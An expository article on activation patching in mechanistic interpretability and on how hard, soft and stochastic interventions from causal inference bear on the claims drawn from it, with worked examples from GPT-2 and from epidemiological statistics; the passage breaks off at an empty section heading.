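# Soft and stochastic interventions for testing causal claims in interpretability

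## What does activation patching do, and what is concluded from it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines a trained neural network's intermediate computations to try to work out how it produces its outputs. Its standard experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs a network on one input, replaces one of its internal states with a value saved from a run on another input, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers also call this procedure, or close variants of it, causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. If the output changes a lot, the replaced state has something to do with the behaviour under study, but researchers disagree about how much more they can conclude.

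Causal inference, the theory of how to establish causes and effects, distinguishes setting a variable to a fixed value from shifting it, altering part of it or drawing its value at random. Part of the difficulty is that patching sets a fixed value, but researchers often state their conclusions from it without specifying a kind of change.

### The network as a causal model

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use heavily). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector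 at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already there, so each position carries a running sum, called the residual stream, through the layers. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. An activation is the vector of numbers that a part of the network computes on a given input.

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function (its mechanism) that computes it from its causes. A neural network already fits this definition. Its activations are the variables, and the operations that compute each activation from earlier ones are the mechanisms. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output and calls any variable between the two a mediator.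 The researcher decides what counts as one variable, which may be the output of a whole layer, one attention head (an attention block contains several, working in parallel), a single neuron, or a direction in activation space that matches no single neuron.

Unlike an epidemiologist studying a patient's body, a researcher studying a neural network can record every variable and set any of them to an exact value, and the same input gives the same activations every time. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts networks with the weather, brains and economies in the same way. It also points out that researchers already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network. But those facts are vectors and weight matrices, which give a human reader no understanding. Interpretability researchers want a short description, such as "this activation carries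 whether the subject is singular or plural", and such a description can be wrong even when every measurement behind it is exact.

### One interchange intervention, step by step

The prompt "The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are", because the verb agrees with "keys", not "cabinet". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) studies sentences with this structure, such as "The mother behind the cars approves". A researcher might want to find where GPT-2 Small holds the information that the subject is plural shortly before it produces its scores for the verb. The procedure below largely follows *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024).

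1. Write a second prompt that differs only in the respect of interest and has the same number of tokens: "The key near the cabinet".
2. Choose a site in the network, for instance the residual stream at the last position ("cabinet") after layer 8.
3. Run the network on "The keys near the cabinet" and save the activation at that site. This prompt is the source input, because it supplies the new value.
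4. Run the network on "The key near the cabinet". This is the base input, whose run the researcher alters. When the computation reaches the site, discard the vector that it has just produced there and put the saved one in its place.
5. Let layers 9 to 12 compute as usual, and compare the scores for "are" and "is".

Every other position keeps its base value. The vector at "key" is still that of a singular noun, and the attention blocks in layers 9 to 12 can still carry information from there to the last position. The patched run therefore mixes the two prompts, and its output usually falls between theirs.

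A common measure is the logit difference, the network's score for one answer minus its score for another; here, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose it is 3 on the unaltered "keys" prompt (the clean run), −2 on the unaltered "key" prompt (the corrupted run) and 2 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put such results on a common scale, which gives the recovery score:

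recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 4/5 = 0.8

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference rather than the plain probability of the right answer, partly because using the probability can miss components that work against that answer.

A high recovery score can be uninformative, depending on the site patched. Patching the last position after the final layer would give a recovery of exactly 1 in any transformer and for any behaviour, because the scores for the next token depend on nothing else. The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and corrupted them either by swapping the landmark for another or by adding random noise to its embedding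 (the vector that enters the first layer). For the same network and facts, the effect of patching the MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped landmarks.

Researchers also run the experiment in reverse, with the clean prompt as the base and the corrupted prompt as the source. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the version above denoising. The two can give different results for the same component.

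### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians developed a vocabulary for this kind of experiment, called mediation analysis, long before anyone applied it to language models. Let x be the base input and x′ the source input. Let M(x) be the activation at the site when the network runs on x, and let Y(x, m) be the logit difference when the network runs on x with the site set to m.

- The total effect is the change in output when the whole input changes: Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)). In the example it is 3 − (−2) = 5.
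- The indirect effect is the part that passes through the site. The input stays as it was, and only the activation takes the value it would have had on the other input: Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)). In the example it is 2 − (−2) = 4.
- The direct effect is the part that goes round the site. The input changes, and the activation keeps its old value: Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x)).

The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. The indirect and direct effects need not sum to the total, so a score of 0.8 does not generally mean that 80 per cent of the effect goes through this site and 20 per cent goes elsewhere. Measuring the direct effect takes another patched run, on "The keys near the cabinet" with the activation from "The key near the cabinet". If the logit difference in that run were 0.5, the direct effect would be 0.5 − (−2) = 2.5, and the two effects would sum to 6.5, more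 than the total of 5. They sum to the total only when the site's contribution does not depend on what the rest of the network is computing, which is usually not the case in a non-linear network.

Finlayson and colleagues measured indirect effects for single neurons, using 300 prompts for each type of sentence. They changed the input by swapping the subject between singular and plural, and measured the output as the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. In GPT-2, when the verb directly followed its subject, the effects of the strongest neurons grew towards the last layers. When anything separated the subject and verb, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers, with another peak at the very bottom, and fell to zero at the top. In a network with random weights, the effects stayed close to zero above the lowest layer, so the pattern comes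 from training. The researchers took the two profiles as evidence of two distinct mechanisms for subject-verb agreement.

That may be right, but it goes beyond what was measured. The profiles show in which layers overwriting one neuron at a time has a large effect. A single mechanism might produce similar profiles if it were spread over more neurons in some sentences than in others.

### From an effect to a mechanism

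Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such inferences by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, whose levels are association (two things vary together), intervention (changing one changes the other) and counterfactual (in this very instance, the outcome would have been different if the cause had been). Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level. If a simple classifier can tell from the activation at "cabinet" whether the subject is plural, that shows only association, because the network may not use this information. Patching gives evidence about interventions, so it supports the claim that this replacement changes the verb, on average, over the prompts tested. On Joshi and colleagues' account, it does not show that the patched part is *the* agreement mechanism, or that the result will hold for other prompts.

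They also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. A language model, under human oversight, classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by the rung of the method and the rung of the wording. In 53.5 per cent of the claims, the wording was on a higher rung than the method, typically because a paper described a patching result with a verb such as "encodes" or referred to "the circuit". This figure is uncertain, since seven models that repeated the classification with a fixed prompt gave figures from 34 to 66 per cent. The result also depends heavily on how single words are classified. The study's codebook counts "encodes" as counterfactual language, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to practitioners counts "X encodes Y" as a claim of association.

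Pearl's rungs are too coarse here because every patching result starts from the same rung. The claims below are closer to what papers assert, and are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about the activation at "cabinet" after layer 8 | Further assumption |
|---|---|
| Replacing it changes the choice between "are" and "is" on these prompts | The logit difference captures the behaviour of interest |
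| The network needs it | Inserting the wrong value amounts to removing the right one, and no other part makes up for the loss |
| It is sufficient | The base run already supplies everything else that the behaviour requires |
| It carries the number of the subject | No rival variable predicts the same patched outputs |
| The network uses it in this way on ordinary inputs | The patched run takes the same routes through the network as an ordinary run |

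The claim that the edit changes the output is nearly a report of the experiment, but its scope is limited. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between two prompts. Both prompts in the example are in English and call for a present-tense verb, so patching will not reveal the parts of the network that handle the language or the tense, however important they are.

Noising tests whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour, but the result can mislead in both directions. Putting the singular activation into the plural run removes the information "plural" and also adds the information "singular", which may itself push the output towards "is". If the behaviour breaks, this shows that the wrong value does harm, but not that the right one is necessary. Noising can also miss an activation that matters, because other components may compensate for its loss. Heimersheim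 and Nanda describe backup heads, which are attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task. In one case they made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes the more general point that when several causes are each enough for an effect, removing one at a time can miss them entirely. He adds that dependence in networks is generally not transitive. A can matter to B and B to C while A makes no difference to C, so a researcher cannot simply chain pairwise results into a circuit.

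Joshi and colleagues place necessity on the counterfactual rung, beyond what ordinary patching can establish, because it requires a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed. This seems too strict for a network, which is its own structural model. Once the weights and the prompt are given, there is no hidden factor left to infer, so rerunning the prompt with the patch in place yields the counterfactual output for that prompt. Joshi and colleagues are also inconsistent on this point, since they list interchange interventions under counterfactual evidence in their checklist but under intervention in their codebook. The meaning of "without this activation" remains open. The activation can be replaced with zeros, an average over many prompts, or a value from one other prompt, and these replacements can give different answers.

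Denoising tests sufficiency, which neither implies necessity nor follows from it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. In denoising, restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, but restoring the head alone does not. A late site like the neuron can score highly because its clean value already includes the results of earlier computation. A sufficient site also need not be unique. Joshi and colleagues object to phrases like "the circuit" mainly because another set of components might pass the same test.

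The claim that the activation carries *the number of the subject* implies a small causal model in which one variable, singular or plural, determines the verb. The model predicts that, for every pair of prompts, the verb will agree with the source's subject after the patch. Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of interchange interventions on which the simple model and the network give the same output. The pair "keys" and "key" is one trial, but it is a poor one for distinguishing the number of the subject from the number of the first noun. Sentences such as "The friend that the lawyers like", which Finlayson and colleagues also used, can separate the two because "like" agrees with the second noun. Even perfect accuracy on "are" and "is" would not rule out the possibility that the network brings the whole noun "keys" to the last position, including its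 meaning. Such a network would pass every trial, and only a different output measure could reveal the difference. Papers sometimes omit such tests. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) concludes from a positive indirect effect alone that a neuron "encodes preferences for correct verb inflections".

The strongest claim is that when the network processes "The keys near the cabinet" without intervention, this activation passes the subject's number on to the verb. Another position paper (Lin and Liu, 2026, *Position*) lists assumptions that patching papers rely on, including that the patch does not activate parallel circuits that are otherwise dormant. Patching might violate this assumption because it combines a vector from one prompt with activations from another, a combination that ordinary text may never produce. The output could then change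 exactly as the simple model predicts, over thousands of pairs, even if the network reaches the same verb by a different mechanism when nobody intervenes.

Lin and Liu looked for statements of such assumptions in ten interpretability papers. Six discussed them in part, but none had a section devoted to them. They also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally reveal one. The ten papers are better evidence, but they may not be representative because Lin and Liu picked them by hand.

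Patching cuts an activation off from its usual causes and sets its value from outside, which causal inference calls a hard intervention. Of the claims on the ladder, only "replacing this activation changes the output" describes this intervention, and a different edit would need a different claim. "The network uses this activation to carry the number of the subject" doesn't describe an edit. If it is true, that should affect what happens when a researcher nudges the activation towards the plural, changes only some of its components, or draws its new value at random from a range of prompts. Joshi and colleagues use a separate notation for edits such as steering and scaling, which don't set the activation to a fixed value, but they put them on the same rung as patching. Which claims on the ladder depend on overwriting the activation with a fixed value?

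## What makes an intervention hard, soft or stochastic?

An intervention on a variable in a structural causal model replaces the variable's mechanism. In the example "The keys near the cabinet", the mechanism at the site is the function M(x), which computes the vector at "cabinet" after layer 8 from the input x. Activation patching replaces this function with a constant, so the site holds the same saved vector for every prompt. Researchers could use many other rules instead. These rules differ in whether the new value still depends on the site's usual causes and, independently, in whether it is deterministic or drawn at random.

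| | One definite value for each input | Value drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut off from its usual causes (hard)** | Zero ablation, mean ablation, a single interchange | Resampling from random inputs |
| **Still dependent on its usual causes (soft)** | Adding a steering vector, scaling, clamping to a range, affine replacement | Adding noise, resampling among inputs that share a property |

Everything in the right-hand column is a stochastic intervention, so a stochastic intervention can be hard or soft.

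The hard methods set an activation to a value that doesn't depend on the current prompt. Zero ablation sets it to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Resampling is the same as a single interchange, except that the researcher draws the source input at random.

With soft methods, the site's new value still depends partly on the prompt. A steering vector is a fixed vector v that researchers add to an activation to shift the output. It might be the average activation on plural prompts minus the average on singular ones. The site then holds M(x) + v, which still differs between "keys" and "key". Scaling multiplies the activation by a number, and clamping replaces any value above a ceiling or below a floor with that limit. Affine replacement computes the activation from its usual causes with a matrix and a constant instead of the network's own function. With added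 noise, the site holds M(x) plus a random vector. Resampling among inputs that share a property might draw the source only from prompts whose subject matches the base prompt's in number, so the new vector depends on the base prompt only through that property.

Some methods combine several cells of the table. In causal scrubbing, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, researchers replace every connection in the network. They draw the source input at random for connections that their hypothesis treats as irrelevant. For the others, they draw it from inputs that give the hypothesised variable the same value.

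Whether an intervention is hard, soft or stochastic depends on the rule that sets the site's value across many inputs, so a single run can't reveal it. In any one run the site holds one vector, and the output is the same whether the researcher added v to M(x) or pasted in the sum. The two interventions differ in what the site would have held on another prompt. An interchange intervention is hard if every prompt in the test receives the same source vector. If each prompt instead receives the vector of its own counterpart, so that "keys" always gets the vector from "key" and the reverse, the intervention is soft because the new value is a function of the base input. Two papers can therefore use the same patching code but average over different kinds of intervention.

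Hard and soft interventions can also differ only slightly. For example, scaling an activation by 0.01 is soft, but scaling it by 0 is zero ablation, which is hard.

### How usage differs

In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines (2006) call hard interventions "structural" and soft ones "parametric", and treat them as two ends of a continuum. They represent an intervention as a switch, I, which has no causes of its own and directly affects only the target variable X. When the switch is off, X follows its ordinary distribution given its causes, P(X | parents). Turning on a structural intervention replaces this term with P(X | I = on), while a parametric one replaces it with P(X | parents, I = on). The other terms in the model don't change.

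Under this definition, random assignment is a hard intervention. In a drug trial, a coin toss determines who gets the drug, so treatment no longer depends on the patient's age or any other characteristic. Adding $10,000 a year to people's incomes is a parametric intervention, because income still depends on education and family background.

Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, divide interventions differently. An atomic intervention sets a variable to a constant, a conditional one sets it to a deterministic function of other variables, and a stochastic one draws it from a specified distribution. Their example of a stochastic intervention is a policy that cuts each person's probability of smoking by 90 per cent if they are under 21. They note that researchers sometimes call such interventions "soft or stochastic", as if the words were synonyms. Papers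 on discovering causal graphs tend to distinguish the two. *SCOUT* (2026) counts shifts, changes of scale and altered functions as soft because the variable keeps its links to its parents, and *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) refers to "hard stochastic" interventions.

Definitions also differ on whether a soft intervention can give a variable new direct causes. Correa and Bareinboim allow it. In one of their examples, a school stops offering tutoring to whoever asks for it and makes it compulsory for students with low grades. Tutoring then depends directly on grades, which used to affect it only through motivation, and no longer depends on motivation. Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, rule this out. Their replacement function can use only direct causes that the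 variable already had, and it must produce the same type of value. A hard intervention is then the special case in which the function is constant. Geiger and colleagues, in their later paper, allow any replacement function. For example, a researcher might copy the vector at "keys" after layer 8 into the position of "cabinet" within the same run. Neither vector is a cause of the other, because the network computes them in parallel. This edit is a soft intervention under Geiger and colleagues' definition but not under Massidda and colleagues' definition.

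### Swapping only part of an activation

Many interpretability methods change a subspace of an activation, such as the one direction that seems to carry grammatical number, and leave the rest alone. Let P be the projection onto that subspace, x the base input and x′ the source input. After the swap, the site holds

M(x) − P M(x) + P M(x′).

The first two terms come from the base run, so the edit has to use the old mechanism M to produce them for every prompt. A replacement vector specified in advance is not enough. Geiger and colleagues call this type of edit an interventional. A hard intervention specifies a value, a soft one specifies a function, and an interventional specifies how to turn the old function into a new one.

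In one example, a variable X takes values from 0 to 9, and a variable Y is true when X is greater than 5. An intervention can replace Y's function with "true when X is at most 5" or negate the output of its existing function. Either edit, applied once, produces the same model. Repeating the replacement has no further effect, but repeating the negation restores the original model because negation depends on the existing mechanism. Adding a steering vector v also depends on the existing mechanism M, so adding it twice gives M(x) + 2v.

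A subspace swap also depends on the old mechanism, but in other respects it behaves like a hard intervention. Geiger and colleagues single out two properties of hard interventions. The order of two interventions on different variables makes no difference, and the later of two interventions on the same variable erases the earlier one. Some interventionals have both properties, and one of their examples is an edit that fixes a single digit of a number. Changing the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397, which depends on the old number, but changing the tens digit again erases the first change. Swaps in perpendicular subspaces work the same way, because after a suitable rotation of the activation space, each subspace has its own coordinates, which the swap sets to fixed values. Steering differs in that a later intervention does not erase an earlier one on the same variable.

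A subspace swap is therefore hard with respect to the subspace but soft with respect to the whole activation. How we classify ordinary patching also depends on which variable we consider, since it is hard with respect to the vector at "cabinet" but changes only part of the state after layer 8.

### Every test at one site is a weighted set of hard interventions

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) points out that a network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention determine its output. A researcher can therefore express the average result of any soft or stochastic intervention on one site in terms of the results of hard ones.

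Let p(x) be the probability that the test uses input x, and q(h | x) the probability that the intervention sets the site to the vector h when the input is x. Let f(x, h) be the output, such as the logit difference, when the researcher runs the network on x and sets the site to h. This is the quantity Y(x, m) from the definition of the indirect effect.

1. The input x and the vector h occur together with probability p(x) q(h | x).
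2. Later layers receive h from the site and everything else from the run on x. The rule that produced h has no other route to the output, so the output is f(x, h), exactly as if the researcher had set h by force.
3. Averaging over all the pairs gives

mean output = Σₓ Σₕ p(x) q(h | x) f(x, h).

The formula covers every cell of the classification. A deterministic rule gives probability 1 to a single h for each x, and a hard rule uses the same q for every x. For a steering vector v, the formula reduces to the average of f(x, M(x) + v). If the intervention adds continuous noise, an integral replaces the sum over h.

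The invented figures used earlier for the agreement example supply four values of f.

| | Site holds the vector from "keys" | Site holds the vector from "key" |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys near the cabinet" | 3 | 0.5 |
| "The key near the cabinet" | 2 | −2 |

Suppose the test uses each prompt half the time. With no intervention, the mean logit difference is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. Putting the plural vector into both prompts gives (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Exchanging the vectors between the prompts gives (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, and drawing one of the two vectors at random gives the average of all four values, 0.875. These interventions differ only in the weight they give each value.

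Soft and stochastic tests select and weight hard settings, so they add no information beyond the full set of values f(x, h). But researchers never have the full set, because an activation in GPT-2 Small's residual stream is a list of 768 numbers and the possible vectors are endless. Interchange interventions use only vectors that the site takes on some input, while steering can use others. Let v be the vector from "keys" minus the vector from "key". Adding v to the singular prompt's activation gives the plural vector, for which f is already in the table. Adding v to the plural prompt's activation gives a new vector, and the table can't be used to predict what the network will do with it.

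The probability assigned to each intervention also matters. In one of Asiaee's examples, a random mask determines which coordinates of a simplified model to swap, and each coordinate enters the mask with probability p. The test covers mild changes at p = 0.1 and much more severe ones at p = 0.5, so a good score at one value supports a different claim from a good score at the other.

Averages can also hide effects. Suppose the value 0.5 in the table were −1. Swapping the vector at the site would then lower the logit difference by 4 on the plural prompt and raise it by 4 on the singular prompt. The mean under random resampling would be (3 − 1 + 2 − 2)/4 = 0.5, the same as with no intervention, so a researcher who saw only the two means would conclude that the site has no effect.

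This loss comes from the averaging, not from the random draw. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) proves that setting a variable to a given value has the same effect on the other variables as randomising it and keeping only the cases where it took that value. Correa and Bareinboim make the same observation about randomised trials. In a network, a researcher who records the prompt, the drawn vector and the output of each run has measured f(x, h) for every pair that came up. If the distribution of h depends on the prompt, the researcher has to compare runs on the same prompt, because otherwise different vectors would be paired with different mixes of prompts.

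Statisticians use the same kind of weighted average for treatments given to people, as in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017). They have to estimate f from the treatments people happened to receive, which requires positivity, whereas interpretability researchers can compute f by running the network with the vector in place.

The identity holds for one site. If a researcher steers at several layers, the vector at a later site depends on the edit at an earlier one, so the sum must run over joint settings of all the sites. Hard interventions on each site separately do not supply the values for those joint settings.

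### Discovering an unknown causal structure

Outside interpretability, researchers often do not know which variables affect which, and the choice between hard and soft interventions then matters in ways that the weighting identity does not show. Eberhardt and Scheines asked how many experiments are needed to find the complete causal graph of N variables. They assumed that the graph has no cycles, that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones, and that each variable's probability depends only on its direct causes (the Markov condition). They also assumed faithfulness, which rules out causal paths that cancel each other exactly, and they ignored sampling error.

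Hard interventions can remove the evidence a researcher is looking for. Suppose A and B both cause C and are also linked to each other. Randomising C cuts its incoming links, so C becomes independent of both A and B. The result would have been the same if neither had any effect on C. The researcher needs a second experiment, such as randomising A, to tell the two cases apart.

A soft intervention leaves the links in place and reveals their direction through a pattern called an unshielded collider, in which two independent causes of a variable become dependent once its value is known. Suppose a researcher gives $10,000 a year to randomly chosen people. Across the whole group, the bonus is unrelated to education. But among people who now have an income of exactly $50,000, those who received the bonus would otherwise have had $40,000, so they tend to have less education than those who didn't.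 This pattern shows that education is a cause of income.

Eberhardt and Scheines apply the test to three variables in which A causes both B and C, and C causes B. In a single experiment, the researcher nudges A and B independently of each other. The nudge to B forms a collider with A and another with C, so both cause B. A and C remain dependent whatever else the researcher holds constant, so they must be directly linked. The nudge to A does not form a collider with C, so C does not cause A, and the link must run from A to C.

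For the worst case, they give these numbers of experiments:

| Intervention | One variable per experiment | Several variables at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | N − 1 | log₂(N) + 1 |
| Soft | N − 1 | 1 |

A researcher who can intervene on only one of N variables per experiment needs N − 1 experiments, whether the interventions are hard or soft, because skipping two variables could leave the direction of the link between them unknown. If the researcher can intervene on several variables at once, one experiment is enough with soft interventions, because they do not interfere with each other and all N − 1 can be made at the same time. Combining hard interventions helps less, because randomising two variables together removes any link between them. With eight variables, the researcher needs seven experiments when intervening on one at a time, four when combining hard interventions, and one when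 combining soft interventions.

The single soft experiment looks less remarkable given that each nudge has to vary independently from one subject to the next, which puts many different conditions into one experiment. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) compared hard and soft interventions on the same list of targets. If the researcher also has data without any intervention, and there are no hidden common causes, both kinds narrow the possibilities to the same set of graphs. Without the baseline data, hard interventions can do better. For example, with two linked variables and one experiment on each, hard interventions reveal the direction of the link, but soft ones may not.

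Soft interventions also have drawbacks. They require more independence tests that hold many variables constant at once, and these tests need larger samples. More seriously, they do not remove confounding, because the target still responds to any hidden common cause. Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2025), in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions*, give an example in which X affects Z, Z affects Y, and a hidden variable affects both Z and Y. The researcher wants to know whether X also affects Y directly. If the researcher sets Z with a hard intervention, any remaining association between X and Y must come from a direct link. After a soft intervention, X still affects Z, so the researcher cannot tell whether the direct link exists.

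Yet when there are hidden causes, a soft intervention can sometimes reveal a link that hard interventions miss. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* constructs two models that agree on every distribution a researcher could get by observing or randomising the three measured variables, although x directly affects z in only one of them. That direct effect depends on a hidden variable, v. When the other relevant variables are all 1, the probability that z is 1 is 0.65 if v is 1 and 0.9 if v is 0. Since v is 1 in 40 per cent of cases, the average is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.8, the same as in the model without the direct effect. A soft intervention on the third variable, y, makes y slightly informative about v, so among cases where y is 1 the weights are no longer 0.4 and 0.6, and the average moves to about 0.796. This difference reveals the direct effect, but it is so small that detecting it would take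 a very large sample.

Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither kind of intervention is stronger in general.

### What carries over to a network

A researcher studying GPT-2 Small already has its causal graph, so reducing the number of experiments needed to find it is of little use. The theorems also would not apply directly, because they assume faithfulness, and Eberhardt points out that deterministic relations trivially violate it.

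Confounding is also much less of a problem, because the researcher can run the same prompt with and without the steering vector, which keeps the input constant. The comparison gives the exact effect of the edit on that prompt, without sampling error. The correlation across prompts between the steered activation and the output would still be confounded, because the input affects every activation in the network. For example, the word "keys" affects the vector at "cabinet", and it also affects the verb by routes that bypass that vector.

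Eberhardt's puzzle also disappears if every cause is recorded, including the noise. It can return in a different form when a paper reports only an average over prompts. The input then acts as the hidden variable, and opposite effects on different prompts can cancel, as in the earlier example where the mean stayed at 0.5.

One lesson from causal discovery that applies to networks is that overwriting an activation removes the evidence of how it responds to its causes. Patching the vector at "cabinet" shows what later layers do with the new vector, but not how layers 1 to 8 produced the old one. If a researcher patches an early site and then overwrites a later one, the overwriting also erases the early patch's effect through the later site. If the researcher steers at both sites instead, both edits can reach the output.

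Measuring a direct effect requires a hard intervention, because the vector at "cabinet" has to stay constant while the subject changes. Under steering, the vector would still change with the subject.

### Soft does not mean close to natural

An intervention is soft if the variable still depends on its causes, even if the change to its value is large. For example, adding 100v to a site's value M(x) is a soft intervention. The difference between the site's values on "keys" and on "key" is unchanged, so the site responds to the prompt as fully as before. But its new values may be far from any vector that the network computes on ordinary text.

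Geiger and colleagues warn that steering can take activations outside the range that real inputs produce. It can even change an activation that is the same for every input. An interchange intervention on that activation would have no effect, because every source input produces the same vector. Steering could therefore let a researcher control the output through a part of the network that plays no role in distinguishing inputs. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), describes steering as fragile, with effects that depend heavily on the layer, the strength and the prompts. A vector that improves one behaviour can also make the text less coherent.

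Hard interventions vary just as much. Resampling from random inputs and mean ablation both make the site independent of the current input. Resampling inserts a vector that the network computed at that site on a real input, even if that vector never occurs together with the rest of the current run. Mean ablation inserts the average of many activations, which may be a vector that no input produces.

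## What does the statistics of stochastic interventions add?

Epidemiologists and social scientists often have to infer an intervention's effect from records because they cannot carry it out. They usually estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome if everyone had received a treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody had. But some people could never have been in one of those two conditions, and statisticians turned to soft and stochastic interventions largely to avoid asking about such cases. They later found that drawing a value at random can suggest a mechanism where none exists, a problem that also affects experiments on neural networks.

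### Cases that could not occur

Positivity requires that the values an intervention sets could have occurred in the given circumstances. For the average treatment effect, everyone must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it, whatever their characteristics. McClean, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations*, call this weak positivity. Strong positivity requires every such probability to exceed a fixed minimum, because estimates become very uncertain when a probability is close to zero. The paper compares dialysis providers in New York State, where asking how every patient would fare at every provider would include patients who live much too far away to attend.

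*Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways positivity can fail. In a structural violation, people with certain characteristics never receive the treatment, so collecting more data will not help. In a practical violation, they could receive it, but the dataset contains few or no cases where they did. Any estimate for these people then comes mainly from the statistical model's extrapolation.

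Practical violations of positivity become more common when treatment is repeated. A treatment that is either given or withheld at each of ten time points has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Edward Kennedy calculates in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* that even a simple randomised trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to keep the chance of missing any sequence below 1 per cent.

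### A shift that stays within the observed range

A modified treatment policy changes each person's treatment by a rule that depends on the treatment they would otherwise have received, which makes it a soft intervention. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) traces these policies to papers by Díaz and van der Laan in 2012 and by Haneuse and Rotnitzky in 2013. Díaz and Hejazi extended them to mediation analysis in 2020.

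They need a weaker form of positivity. Let a be a person's treatment, x their characteristics and d(a, x) their treatment under the policy. If people with characteristics x can receive treatment a, they must also be able to receive d(a, x), but they don't have to be eligible for every treatment.

Hoffman and colleagues use the length of lung cancer operations as an example. A policy that shortens every operation by 15 minutes is bound to violate positivity, because no data exist on operations 15 minutes shorter than the shortest one. Restricting the policy to operations that can be shortened avoids this:

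d(a, x) = a − 15 if patients with characteristics x have had operations of a − 15 minutes, and d(a, x) = a otherwise.

Suppose operations on a certain type of patient have taken every length from 50 minutes upwards. The policy cuts a 90-minute operation to 75 minutes and a 70-minute one to 55, but it leaves a 60-minute one unchanged because no operation on such a patient has taken 45 minutes. The average reduction for these three patients is 10 minutes rather than 15.

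The comparison has to be with similar patients, because a time of 45 minutes might be common in the hospital as a whole but never seen for this type of patient. The same problem arises when a policy changes several quantities at once, because the combination can be unusual even if each new value is ordinary. Koo and colleagues study mixtures of pesticides, in which five of the seven classes have a correlation above 0.8 with another class. In their illustration with two exposures, a 30 per cent reduction moves many observations into regions with few data points when the correlation is 0.9, but moves few there when it is 0.2.

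### Changing the odds of treatment

Kennedy's incremental propensity score intervention changes the probability of treatment. The propensity score, π, is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. The intervention multiplies the odds, π/(1 − π), by a number δ that the researcher chooses. The new probability is

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

For a person with a 2 per cent chance of treatment and δ = 2, this gives

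q = (2 × 0.02) / (2 × 0.02 + 0.98) = 0.04/1.02 ≈ 0.039.

The person's chance of treatment rises from 2 to about 3.9 per cent, whereas the average treatment effect would require raising it to 100 per cent. With the same δ, a chance of 50 per cent becomes 67 per cent, and chances of 0 and 100 per cent do not change.

This last property removes the need for positivity. A person's expected outcome under the intervention is q times the mean outcome with treatment plus (1 − q) times the mean outcome without it. If people with the same characteristics never receive the treatment, their mean outcome with treatment is unknown, but q is 0, so the unknown value drops out. The intervention is stochastic because it draws the treatment at random, and soft because the probability of treatment still depends on the person's characteristics.

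Kennedy applied the method to the effect of imprisonment on marriage, using ten years of data on 4,781 young Americans. The analysis estimated how many would be married if everyone's odds of imprisonment changed by the same factor, whereas the standard analysis would compare everyone being in prison every year with no one ever being in prison. At the end of the study, 29.4 per cent were married. The estimate fell to 28.1 per cent with doubled odds and 23.6 per cent with quadrupled odds, but rose only to 29.7 per cent with halved odds. The evidence that changing the odds had any effect was borderline (p = 0.049). Incremental interventions also still require the assumption that the data include every common cause of imprisonment and marriage.

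### What the new questions leave out

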